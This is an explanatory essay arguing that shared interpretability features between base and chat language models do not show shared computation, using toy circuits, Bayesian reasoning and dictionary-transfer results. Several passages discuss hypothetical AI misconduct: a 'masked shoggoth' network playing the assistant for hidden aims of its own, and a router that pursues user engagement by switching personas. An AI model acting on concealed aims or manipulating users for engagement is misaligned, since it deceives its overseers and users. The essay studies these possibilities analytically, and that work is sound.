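# Why shared features between base and chat models need not mean shared cognition

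## The inference from shared features to a mask

Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are trained in two stages. In the first, developers train a neural network on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), which produces a base model. A base model has no character of its own and continues whatever text it is given, such as part of a mystery novel or a forum argument. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the same network into a chat model by training it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. They fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a network that could play any character has then learned to play one nearly all the time.

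Mechanistic interpretability researchers have compared chat models with the base models they came from and found mostly the same internal representations in both. Some readers infer that the chat model thinks the way the base model does, and that its assistant character is a thin mask. Whether they are right matters for safety work, because a team that accepted the inference could study a base model once and trust that most of its findings still held after post-training.

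The idea is somewhat plausible at first, because a base model can already act as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue, sometimes preceded by sample conversations, and let the base model complete the assistant's turn. Post-training therefore starts from a network that can roughly play the part.

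### Features, latents and dictionaries

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for directions in the space of possible activations. A feature is a direction that the model uses to represent something, such as "this request is harmful". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the term more widely to include curved structures, but adds the useful condition that a feature must both predict the presence of its concept and causally affect what the model does with it.

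Nobody can read features off a network directly. The common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few ingredients at a time. It approximates each activation *h* as a weighted sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *z* measures how strongly that direction is present for the current token. Training a standard SAE jointly minimizes the squared distance between *h* and the sum and a penalty λ(|*z*₁| + … + |*z*ₙ|), which pushes most of the *z* values to zero. A latent is a direction together with its rule for when to fire, and the dictionary is the full set of latents. The reconstruction error is the difference between *h* and the sum.

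Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, give a latent that shows how this looks in practice. It fires strongly on the question "How to build a bomb?" and stays at zero on harmless text. When they pushed the chat version of Gemma 2 2B along latents of this kind while it answered "How do I make cheese?", it refused. The firing pattern alone would make the latent a good detector of harmful requests. The refusals are evidence that the model uses such directions. (This latent belongs to the minority that Dumas and colleagues classed as specific to the chat model.)

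A latent is a researcher's estimate of a feature in the model, and that estimate can be wrong. A dictionary may contain two latents for one concept, or dead latents, which never fire. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead latents in a badly tuned dictionary at 10 to 50 percent. They also warn that a direction that can switch refusal on or off may be only one of several structures a model uses to represent refusal.

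A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them. Researchers describe this use in terms of circuits. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, in which nodes are components or features and edges carry information from one node to another. Here, "computation" means which features cause which other features and outputs, on which inputs. "Cognition" will mean the same thing throughout, with no claim about experience or consciousness. In the bomb example, the computation includes what makes the feature fire, what it causes in later layers, and whether the result is a refusal or the next line of a thriller.

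Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model between two stages of training. Barez and colleagues include two kinds of difference: features or circuits that only one of the models has, and differences in how the models use the ones they share.

### Two claims inside one picture

The mask picture started as a joke. In December 2022, a month after the launch of ChatGPT, the Twitter user TetraspaceWest drew the base model GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. Beside it was the same monster holding up a smiley face, which represented GPT-3 after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the online RLHF Book, another user's version in February 2023 turned the joke into a diagram of training. The creature stood for pre-training, a small human face for supervised fine-tuning, and the smiley on a stick for RLHF. Goujon and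 Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, treat the meme as an analogy that AI researchers and enthusiasts use to pass on knowledge. The meme also reached the technical literature, where Dumas and colleagues introduce model diffing partly as a way to study the mask without having to understand the whole creature.

The drawing conflates two claims. The first is that post-training changes little, so the assistant persona (the character the chat model writes as) is a thin layer over a largely unchanged base model. The second is that something behind the persona has its own aims and uses the persona as a front.

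Either claim could be true without the other. Post-training might change little in a network that has no aims, so the chat model would be a text predictor that mostly writes one character. Or post-training might change the network a great deal and create aims in the process. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so agency can arise without a stock of human characters to draw on.

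The two claims also need different evidence. Comparing the internals of two networks can provide evidence about size, but testing for hidden aims requires finding goal-directed behaviour that the assistant's own character doesn't explain.

### The persona selection model

The most developed recent account of how the base model and the assistant are related is the persona selection model, proposed by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They credit its main ideas to earlier writers. They gave a Claude base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. They argue that a network must model what David wants and what Linda does not know to predict this continuation. Trained on enough text, the network becomes able to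 simulate a vast range of people and invented characters, which they call personas.

On this account post-training selects among the personas and refines the chosen one. Suppose developers train the model to give answer *y* to prompt *x*. The model can be thought of as holding many hypotheses about what sort of character the assistant is, and training strengthens those under which the assistant would have said *y*. In its strictest form the idea is Bayes' rule:

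P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona)

Marks and colleagues think this strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but they find the general picture useful for predicting how assistants behave. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to individuate minds in language models, summarises the proposal as a shift of weight towards the assistant, with the other characters remaining in the repertoire. The proposal's central thesis is that the assistant character's traits largely determine what the AI system does, so anyone trying to predict the system should ask what the character would do.

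This thesis differs from the mask picture, in which a mask hides whatever produces the behavior. Here, the persona itself has the beliefs, preferences and goals. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer piece, makes the core claim that post-training refines the assistant persona while "not fundamentally changing its nature". "Its" refers to the persona, which was an enacted human-like character before post-training and remains one afterwards. The sentence does not claim that the network computes the same things as before.

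The paper leaves open how complete its account is and describes a range of views between two extremes. On the "masked shoggoth" view, the network itself has agency. It plays the assistant for its own inscrutable reasons and could stop playing it in an unfamiliar situation. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation engine and the assistant is like a person inside the simulation, so any aims belong to the assistant. A relaxed version of this second view allows post-training to add lightweight machinery that has no aims, such as a filter that blocks sexual content in whatever the engine simulates.

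Marks and colleagues place a "router" between the extremes. This is a simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that chooses which persona to run. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, the router could switch characters until one held the user's attention, and the system would pursue engagement although no single character had that goal. A small change to the network may therefore not be harmless, since a router could be a minor addition that gave the system a new aim while leaving every persona as it was.

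The paper draws a modest conclusion from dictionary studies. SAEs trained on a base model usually work well on the chat model made from it, which the paper takes as a sign that post-training mostly leaves the network's "conceptual vocabulary" in place. It also notes that the transfer is imperfect and that some representations appear only after post-training. Vocabulary is the right comparison for what such studies measure, since two speakers can use the same words to say very different things.

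### From shared latents to a mask in four steps

Written out, the inference that some readers draw from the same studies goes further:

1. Most latents are shared between the base model and the chat model.
2. So the two models have the same concepts.
3. So they carry out the same computation.
4. So the chat model is the base model with a mask on.

There are decent reasons to find this attractive. A chat model inherits its weights from the base model, and post-training has typically used far less computing power than pre-training. Marks and colleagues also expect training to reuse existing machinery, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. But these reasons to expect similarity don't depend on what a dictionary shows, and the forelimb comparison can support either side, because the bones correspond but the limbs do different jobs. The four statements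 need support from the dictionary evidence, and each "so" adds a claim that the statement before it does not contain.

Inferring shared concepts from shared latents assumes that a latent labelled "shared" represents the same feature in both models, and that the dictionary has captured whatever differs between them. Much of the evidence for shared latents comes from crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once and gives each latent a separate direction in each model. The "shared" label is the output of this fitting procedure, and it can be wrong. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied a standard crosscoder to an ordinary network and a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their directions in the two networks were almost unrelated.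 Those networks differ far more than a base model and its chat version do, so the result is weak evidence of how often the error occurs in base and chat pairs.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) move from shared concepts to shared computation. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found that almost all the latents classed as shared had aligned directions in the two models. This suggested to them that the features "represent the same concept, and perform the same function, in the two models". The alignment is good evidence that the features represent the same concept, but their function depends on what later layers do when they fire, and comparing directions at one layer does not measure that.

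Lindsey and colleagues do qualify this reading immediately. For a few thousand latents, the directions were unrelated or even opposed, and the researchers suspected that the chat model was using an old concept "in a new way". They also labelled the whole note preliminary. Lindsey and Olah, who both worked on the note, later co-wrote the persona selection paper, which uses narrower wording about vocabulary.

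A similar step appears in work that uses no dictionary. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of how language models represent emotion, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. The probes did equally well on base and instruction-tuned models. The paper takes this as direct support for the persona selection model: post-training "refines access to existing representations" rather than building them from scratch. Equal probe scores do support the view that information about emotion is present before post-training. But access concerns what the model uses, and as Barez and colleagues stress, a probe shows what an observer can decode from an activation, which the model may or may not use.

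*SharedSAE* (2026) fits one dictionary to several language models from different families, and claims only that such a dictionary can be learned for the models it tested. If a common dictionary were enough to establish common computation, it would do so for these models too, although they have no training in common. Yet nobody concludes that one of them is another in disguise. A defender of the inference can fairly reply that a chat model, unlike a model from another family, started with the base model's weights. But that argument rests on inheritance, and the share of common latents does not show how much a given change to inherited weights alters the computation.

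Statement 3 cannot be literally true, because base and chat models give different outputs to the same prompts, so some step between input and output must differ. A defender would have to claim that the models perform nearly the same computation, and would need a way to measure "nearly". Counting latents is a poor measure because it gives a rare latent the same weight as one that determines whether the model refuses.

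The last step concerns agency. Even if post-training left the computation almost untouched, that would support the claim about size but not the claim about hidden aims. Marks and colleagues reason the other way. They expect the persona account to be more complete the more of a chat model's computation comes from the base model, because on the usual view a base model predicts text and has no aims of its own. Someone who accepts the dictionary evidence and still believes in the shoggoth must hold either that the base model already had aims or that post-training put them there. Marks and colleagues mention the first position only in a footnote, as especially extreme, and the second implies that post-training did more than add a mask.

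## Why the same features can serve different computations

A dictionary describes the activations at one layer of a network. What the network computes also depends on its weights, because weights in earlier layers write features into the activation, and weights in later layers read those features and write new ones. Lindsey and colleagues measure the connection between two features by taking the dot product of the direction along which the earlier feature writes and the direction from which the later one reads. The dot product is large when the two directions line up, and multiplying it by the earlier feature's activity gives that feature's input to the later one. In one of their examples, a later feature for words that express uniqueness got its strongest inputs from earlier features for single words such as "special" and "exceptional". Two networks can contain the same two features but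 connect them with different strengths.

### A toy circuit

Suppose that one layer of a small network holds only two features. Feature *q* is 1 if the text asks a question and 0 otherwise. Feature *d* is 1 if the text has dangerous content and 0 otherwise. From these the next layer computes a score *s*, and the network answers when *s* is above zero and refuses when it is below zero. The base model and the chat model compute the score differently:

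Base model: *s* = 2*q*

Chat model: *s* = 2*q* − 3*d*

For a question about making cheese, *q* is 1 and *d* is 0, so both models score 2 and answer. For a question about building a bomb, both features are 1. The base model still scores 2 and answers, but the chat model scores 2 − 3 = −1 and refuses.

Write the activation as *h* = *qu* + *dv*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular unit vectors. The base model reads *h* with the vector 2*u*, and the chat model reads it with 2*u* − 3*v*. Both models compute the same *h* for every text, so a dictionary works equally well for both, and a researcher who compares their features will find complete overlap. A better dictionary would not reveal the difference between the models, because that difference is in the vector that reads *h*.

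A dictionary at the next layer might not help either, because both models have a direction for *s* there and the lists of latents would match again. Running the same prompts through both models and comparing the scores would show the difference, but a count of shared latents doesn't include that comparison.

In the base model, *d* has no effect on *s*, but it may well help with other tasks, such as predicting the next line of a thriller. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a system represents more information than its later steps seem to use. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. The paper also cites language models that encode grammatical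 properties their training task does not require.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses the gap between representation and function mathematically for a simple class of networks. One weight matrix, *W*₁, turns the input *x* into a hidden activation *h* = *W*₁*x*, and a second turns that into the output *W*₂*h*. Changing *W*₂ alone changes the output without changing the hidden activations. The toy circuit is an example, with *W*₂ = (2, 0) in the base model and (2, −3) in the chat model. In simulations, Braun and colleagues also tested how well one network's hidden activations predict another's, a common way to compare networks. Pairs that computed the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs that computed different functions. The scores depended more on whether the task had fixed the structure of the hidden layer or left it nearly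 free. These are small linear networks, and the researchers warn that the exact outcomes depend on the set-up, but the result shows that a similarity score can be nearly unaffected by whether two networks compute the same function.

Something similar happens in networks that learn in the ordinary way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to detect two properties of its input, an easy one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It learned both perfectly, but at the last hidden layer the easy property accounted for over half of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5 percent. On a standard similarity measure, the network scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Lampinen and colleagues add that the first similarity is real, since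 both networks compute the easy property. But the score gave little sign that one of them also computed the hard property.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels. The first three are that a layer encodes the feature, that a decoder can read it accurately, and that researchers have recovered its actual direction. The fourth is that a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing behaviour. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth is that the whole account predicts the results of interventions that were not used to fit it. The claim that two models carry out the same computation belongs to the fifth or sixth level, but finding that they share a direction is at most a third-level result for each model.

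### From one changed edge to a different procedure

The toy circuit shows that shared features need not mean identical computation, but it does not show that the chat model's cognition differs in any interesting sense. Only one edge has changed, and the network still detects questions and danger and handles grammar, facts and arithmetic as before. The lightweight content filter that Marks and colleagues allow in their "operating system" view would look much like this change. Someone who holds the mask view can accept the toy circuit and call the extra term −3*d* the mask.

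Models can differ in more ways when the chain of features is longer. Suppose both models have the features *q* and *d* and four more: *m* (the asker states a wish to hurt someone), *c* (the speaker in the text is a cautious character), *h* (someone could get hurt) and *r* (a refusal is coming). Here *h* stands for a feature, not the whole activation as before. The models connect the six features as follows.

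| Step | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could get hurt | *h* = *d* | *h* = *d* + *m* |
| A refusal is coming | *r* = *c* | *r* = *h* |
| Score for answering | *s* = 2*q* − 3*r* | *s* = 2*q* − 1.5*r* |

In a text where someone asks a reckless speaker about explosives and announces a plan to use them, *q*, *d* and *m* are 1 and *c* is 0. In the base model *r* is 0, so the score is 2 and the model answers. In the chat model *h* and *r* are both 2, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the model refuses. If the question is harmless and the speaker is cautious about everything, *q* and *c* are 1 and the rest are 0. The base model then scores −1 and refuses, while the chat model scores 2 and answers. If the content is dangerous but no bad purpose is stated, the chat model scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and answers.

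All six features exist in both models, and dictionaries at each layer could overlap completely. But the base model decides whether to refuse based on who is speaking, while the chat model decides based on what might happen. This comes closer to what people mean by a different way of thinking, because the intermediate steps have changed as well as the decision. The difference between the two cases is a matter of degree, and depends on how many connections have changed, how many tasks use them, and whether an explanation that works for one model still predicts the other on new inputs.

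Recording activity is often not enough to determine how a computation is organised. Hu and colleagues give an example from the mouse brain. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both hemispheres show activity that predicts which movement it will make. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. A recording is consistent with all three arrangements, so Li and colleagues distinguished them in 2016 by briefly silencing neurons in one or both hemispheres. When they silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. This showed that either side could maintain the plan and use the connection between them to restore it in the other.

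### What the rival accounts predict

A defender of the mask picture could accept all this and still think that high overlap makes a mask more likely. Whether it does depends on how much overlap we should expect under each of four competing accounts.

| Account | What post-training did | Why overlap should be high |
|---|---|---|
| Thin persona | Strengthened one character and left the rest mostly alone | The base model's features remain in use |
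| Hidden agent behind the persona | Left existing aims in place, or added some | An agent needs the same knowledge of language and the world |
| Simulator without aims | Changed what the network predicts the assistant will say | The simulation runs on the base model's concepts |
| Substantial rewiring | Changed many connections between inherited features | The new connections join old features |

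In all four views, the chat model starts from the base model's weights, and reusing old features is the easy way to fit new training data. Nearly everyone in this dispute should therefore expect the two models' features to overlap heavily. Even in their operating system view, Marks and colleagues allow that post-training may change how the parts of the network work together while the basic architecture stays the same.

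Bayes' rule shows how little such evidence can do. Suppose that a reader gives even odds to a thin persona and to substantial rewiring, and thinks high overlap has a probability of 0.95 under the first account and 0.90 under the second. These numbers are only illustrative. After learning that overlap is high, the reader should give the thin persona a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The finding raises the reader's estimate from 50 percent to about 51 percent. Ten independent findings of this strength would raise it to about 63 percent. Dictionary studies are not independent, because the inherited weights push them all towards the same result, so ten of them would raise it by less.

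A defender can dispute the 0.90 by arguing that heavy rewiring usually creates many new features, which would make high overlap less likely under that account. Replacing 0.90 with 0.5 would raise the probability of the thin persona to about 66 percent, a real update but still far from proof. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how often a network that learns to do something new also needs new features for it. Marks and colleagues call it "very poorly understood" how far post-training merely elicits what a model could already do. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, and another in which small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Neither study counted features, so we can't use them to estimate how likely high overlap is under heavy rewiring.

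High overlap does count against one account. As Marks and colleagues point out, post-training could have produced an assistant "learned from scratch", with representations unrelated to those the network uses for people and characters in text. If high overlap had a probability of only 0.05 on that account, a reader who started at even odds between a scratch-built assistant and a thin persona would end at 95 percent for the persona. But the overlap would give almost as much support, relative to the scratch-built assistant, to the view that post-training kept the inherited features and substantially rewired how the network uses them. High overlap is also evidence against a hidden agent with alien concepts that reinforcement learning builds beside the old network, though not against one that works with inherited concepts.

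Marks and colleagues qualify their own evidence by noting that features a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. If so, researchers would disproportionately find reused features, and overlap would look high even in a model with much new machinery. Suppose this raised the probability of seeing high overlap from 0.05 to 0.3 for an assistant built from scratch. The probability that the concepts were inherited would then rise only to 76 percent, which still favours inheritance, but less strongly than the raw overlap suggests.

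### The reply from functional role

A better defense of the step from shared features to shared computation is that a feature is partly defined by what it does, as in the definition from Barez and colleagues. If so, base and chat models that share a feature must share at least some of its effects. And if post-training barely changes most weights, later layers use most features much as they did before, so most features keep their roles.

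The toy circuit can look unfair to defenders of the mask picture. The base model reads the layer with 2*u*, while the chat model reads it with 2*u* − 3*v*, and the added part is longer than the original vector. Few of them would call that a small change, though small changes in many layers can add up to a large effect on one score.

Studies of separately trained networks give the reply some support. Lindsey and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, who found that matching features in different models tend to make the same output words more likely. They also cite Schubert and colleagues, who found signs in vision models that matching features come with matching circuits. If matching features tend to play similar roles in separately trained networks, one would expect them to do so at least as much when one network is trained further from the other.

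The mathematics of Braun and colleagues also partly supports the defender's view. In their linear networks, the training data completely determine the hidden layer's similarity matrix for the solutions most robust to small random errors in the weights. This matrix records how alike the hidden activations are for every pair of inputs, so in these solutions it carries real information about the task. Methods that keep weights small push networks toward such solutions, and Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain why different systems often arrive at similar representations. A language model trained under similar pressures would have features that reflect what it does.

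Even in this favourable case, the hidden layer does not determine the output. The formula that Braun and colleagues derive for the similarity matrix depends on which inputs the task treats alike and how strongly, but not on which output goes with which group. Suppose a robust network of this kind answers some questions and refuses others. If a new network is trained on the same data with the two outputs swapped, its best solution has exactly the same similarity matrix. Post-training often requires this sort of change, in which the model keeps a distinction it already draws and attaches a different response to it.

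The definition also creates a difficulty for the reply. If "feature" means a direction that tracks a concept, dictionary studies measure shared features, but the claim about computation does not follow. The claim does follow for every shared feature if the definition includes effects on later layers, but then a dictionary study has not yet shown that the features are shared. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two places if it is active on the same data. This criterion concerns what activates the feature and does not measure its effects on later layers.

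Researchers have to intervene on a feature to check its effects, and even an intervention can mislead. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden loss disrupts downstream circuits, so the first experiment makes the region look more essential than it is. A related problem occurs in language models when researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), because later components can partly make up for the loss. If changing a latent's activation makes both a base model and a chat model refuse, that is evidence of a common effect. To show a common role, Hu and colleagues would want researchers to predict which later quantities should change, which should stay the same, and when.

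A feature can keep most of its connections and still affect behavior differently. Suppose the danger feature has a hundred connections to later features, and post-training changes only the one that leads to refusal. The feature has kept 99 percent of its connections, but the base and chat models behave differently on every dangerous request. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's internal vector for a concept into two parts. One part, which held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, consisted of directions tied to the model's tendency to produce particular words. The other part was the remainder. When they swapped the small part for that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. Shi and colleagues know of no replication,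 and outsiders cannot inspect the models, so the percentages deserve some caution. Still, the experiment gives a reason to weigh connections by their effects before concluding that the unchanged ones matter most.

The reply still makes it reasonable to presume that an ordinary feature, such as one for a grammatical form or a city name, does roughly the same job in the chat model as in the base model. This presumption is weakest for features tied to what post-training rewards and penalises, such as danger, refusal and the assistant's picture of itself. People usually have these features in mind when they ask whether the assistant is a mask.

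### Different dictionaries, same computation

The inference fails in the other direction as well. Suppose that a researcher trains a larger dictionary on the toy chat model and finds, in place of "dangerous content", one latent for weapons (*d*₁) and one for poisons (*d*₂). If every dangerous text concerns exactly one of these, then *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ and the score becomes

*s* = 2*q* − 3*d*₁ − 3*d*₂

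which is the same on every text. Set beside the old dictionary, only *q* has an exact match, yet the model has not changed at all.

Dictionaries readily split features this way. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated artificial data from two clusters of points. A randomly built dictionary with 1,000 latents did better on the combined measure of reconstruction error and sparsity than the best possible dictionary with two latents. A researcher who treated the 1,000 latents as real features would wrongly conclude that the data had fine structure.

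Dictionaries can also differ by chance. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model, changing only the random starting point, and 94 percent of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. The other 6 percent had none. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that latents that fail to reappear from run to run tend to lie in the same small subspaces each time. The dictionaries seem to cover the same regions but divide them differently. Researchers who compare dictionaries from a base and a chat model need this kind of baseline before they attribute a mismatch to a change in the model.

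Networks can also compute the same thing with different representations. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 of the images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network assigned every training image to the same digit as before. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as a more extreme case. Each step corresponds to a step of the ordinary calculation, but anyone who inspected the intermediate values without the key would not recognise them.

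Trained networks rarely look like this, partly because homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. Another reason is sensitivity to error. In further tests on digit recognisers, Braun and colleagues found that adding surplus neurons or rescaling existing ones made a network more sensitive to small errors in its weights, even when it still computed the same thing. But milder versions do occur. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm for a task stayed much the same over training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A base model and its chat version could differ in the same way, so low overlap would not by itself have refuted the mask picture.

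## How much of a dictionary base and chat models share

Researchers measure the overlap between a base model and its chat version in two main ways. They can train a dictionary on the base model alone and test how well it reconstructs the chat model's activations, or train a single dictionary on both models and count the latents that belong to only one. Both methods usually show a lot of overlap, but their percentages measure different things and depend heavily on how researchers built the dictionary.

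### Moving a base dictionary to a chat model

In July 2024, Kissane and colleagues ran an early test of whether SAEs transfer between base and chat models. For each of three open model pairs, they trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model and another on the same layer of the chat model, then applied each SAE to the other model. Lindsey and colleagues cite this test as a sign that fine-tuning mostly preserves a model's representations.

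They reported two scores, for which *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the usual formulas. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (mean of ‖*h* − *μ*‖²)

Here *ĥ* is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation *h*, and *μ* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, one that is no more accurate than always using *μ* scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

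Recovered loss measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers replace each activation with its reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual, and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. If *L* is the normal loss, *L*ᵣ the loss with reconstructions and *L*₀ the loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero, then

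recovered loss = (*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Kissane and colleagues got these scores for the three chat models on text from the Pile, a large public text collection:

| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Latents active per token | Recovered loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base model | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
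| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 18 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B Instruct | Chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B Instruct | Base model | 219 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

The Mistral base dictionary is almost as good as the chat model's own on recovered loss, and the Qwen base dictionary is better. But the base dictionaries explain less variance than the chat dictionaries, by 8 points on Mistral and 17 points on Qwen. Part of the Qwen gap may come from sparsity, since the base dictionary used only 18 latents per token and a dictionary that uses fewer latents usually reconstructs less. Sparsity can't explain the Mistral gap, because the base dictionary used more latents than the chat dictionary on that model.

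Recovered loss looks so high partly because it is measured against the model with every activation set to zero, which predicts very badly. For Mistral Instruct, the normal loss was 1.70 and the zeroed loss was 10.37. With a gap that large, a dictionary that adds 0.10 to the loss still scores almost 99 percent. Kissane and colleagues themselves call the zero baseline very unrealistic. The problem is worse on text that the chat model wrote itself. On Mistral's answers to about 50 instructions, the normal loss was only 0.16. The base dictionary raised it to 0.49, about three times as high, and still scored 97.42 percent. The chat model's own dictionary raised it to 0.46, so the base dictionary was nearly as good, but both lost much of what the model uses to predict its own answers.

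The table also leaves out extremely large activations, which mostly occur at the start of a text. They make up less than 1 percent of the total, but when Kissane and colleagues included them, the base dictionary's explained variance fell to 32 percent on Mistral and −160 percent on Qwen. Brief fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. With the extreme activations included, the Mistral base dictionary explained 65 percent of the chat model's variance after fine-tuning on 5 million tokens, compared with the 800 million used to train a dictionary from scratch. This is decent evidence that the base and chat models share much of a dictionary, because such a short run would probably not be enough to learn a new one.

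On Gemma v1 2B, the base dictionary failed completely. Its explained variance was −1,499 percent, which means the reconstruction error was about 16 times the variance it was supposed to explain. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the base and chat weights, compared with other fine-tuned models. If they are right, transfer depends on how much post-training changes a network's weights, and a result on one pair of models is a poor guide to a pair with heavier post-training. But the failure doesn't show that the chat model had new concepts. A dictionary's directions are fixed, so it would also fail if post-training had only rotated the old concepts into new directions.

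### Newer models and the last layer

The Gemma failure did not recur in Gemma 2. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a base dictionary added 0.863 to the loss of the base version of Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 to that of the chat version. The dictionary transferred well in the sense that it raised the loss by almost the same amount in both models, but both increases are large. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, an increase of 0.863 means that the model gives the correct next token about 42 percent of its usual probability, as a geometric average.

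*Llama Scope* (2024) extended the test to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It applied dictionaries trained on the base model to the chat version, using 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. It found no significant degradation except at the last layer. With one middle-layer dictionary, the added loss was 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. *Llama Scope* attributes this difference to the text rather than to a better fit with the chat model, because predictions in the chat data were less sensitive to small errors.

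*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of model, the diffusion language model Dream-7B, which starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over repeated passes. Wang and colleagues trained base and chat dictionaries with identical settings and inserted each into the chat model at six depths. At the first five, from layer 1 to layer 23, the two dictionaries had nearly the same effect. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary disrupted the model more than the chat dictionary did, and the gap was much larger when the model was answering instructions. They infer that the base model's directions at that depth miss something the chat model uses to follow instructions.

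*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a base dictionary explained 50 percent of the variance at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, measured on 549 refusals and wrong answers from the chat model. The paper calls this result marginal. An earlier check gave 82 percent, but the paper discounts it because the activations came from a different layer than the one used to train the dictionary. There is no matching figure for the base model, so some of the shortfall may be due to the dictionary and not to post-training. The paper gives more weight to an intervention on the features, which flipped the outcome in all 30 cases, so a dictionary can evidently miss half the variance and still contain directions that matter for behaviour.

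The last layer's activation almost directly determines the probabilities of the next token. Base and chat models give different probabilities, so their activations have to differ there, wherever the difference began. Trouble at the last layer is therefore not good evidence for the mask picture, in which the base model stays intact until a thin layer of assistant behavior is added at the end. A change in how middle layers use shared features would also become visible near the output. *Llama Scope* notes that the exceptions near the output may be interesting but does not investigate them.

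Dictionary developers now rely on transfer to save work. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs mainly on the base versions of Gemma 2 and added chat dictionaries for the 9B model for comparison. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the source of the Qwen3 dictionary above, covers seven models and uses the base version for six of them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, provide dictionaries for both versions of every Gemma 3 model they cover, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. However, they start each chat dictionary from the finished base dictionary and fine-tune it on the chat model's answers. They report that, in earlier work, this process rarely required replacing many latents. The shared starting point makes the two dictionaries easy to compare, but it also accounts for some of their similarity, because latents stay the same unless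 fine-tuning changes them.

### Training one dictionary on both models

Transfer tests score the dictionary as a whole and cannot identify which latents belong to which model. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in October 2024, was designed to do this. It can join several layers or several models, such as a base model and its chat version at one layer.

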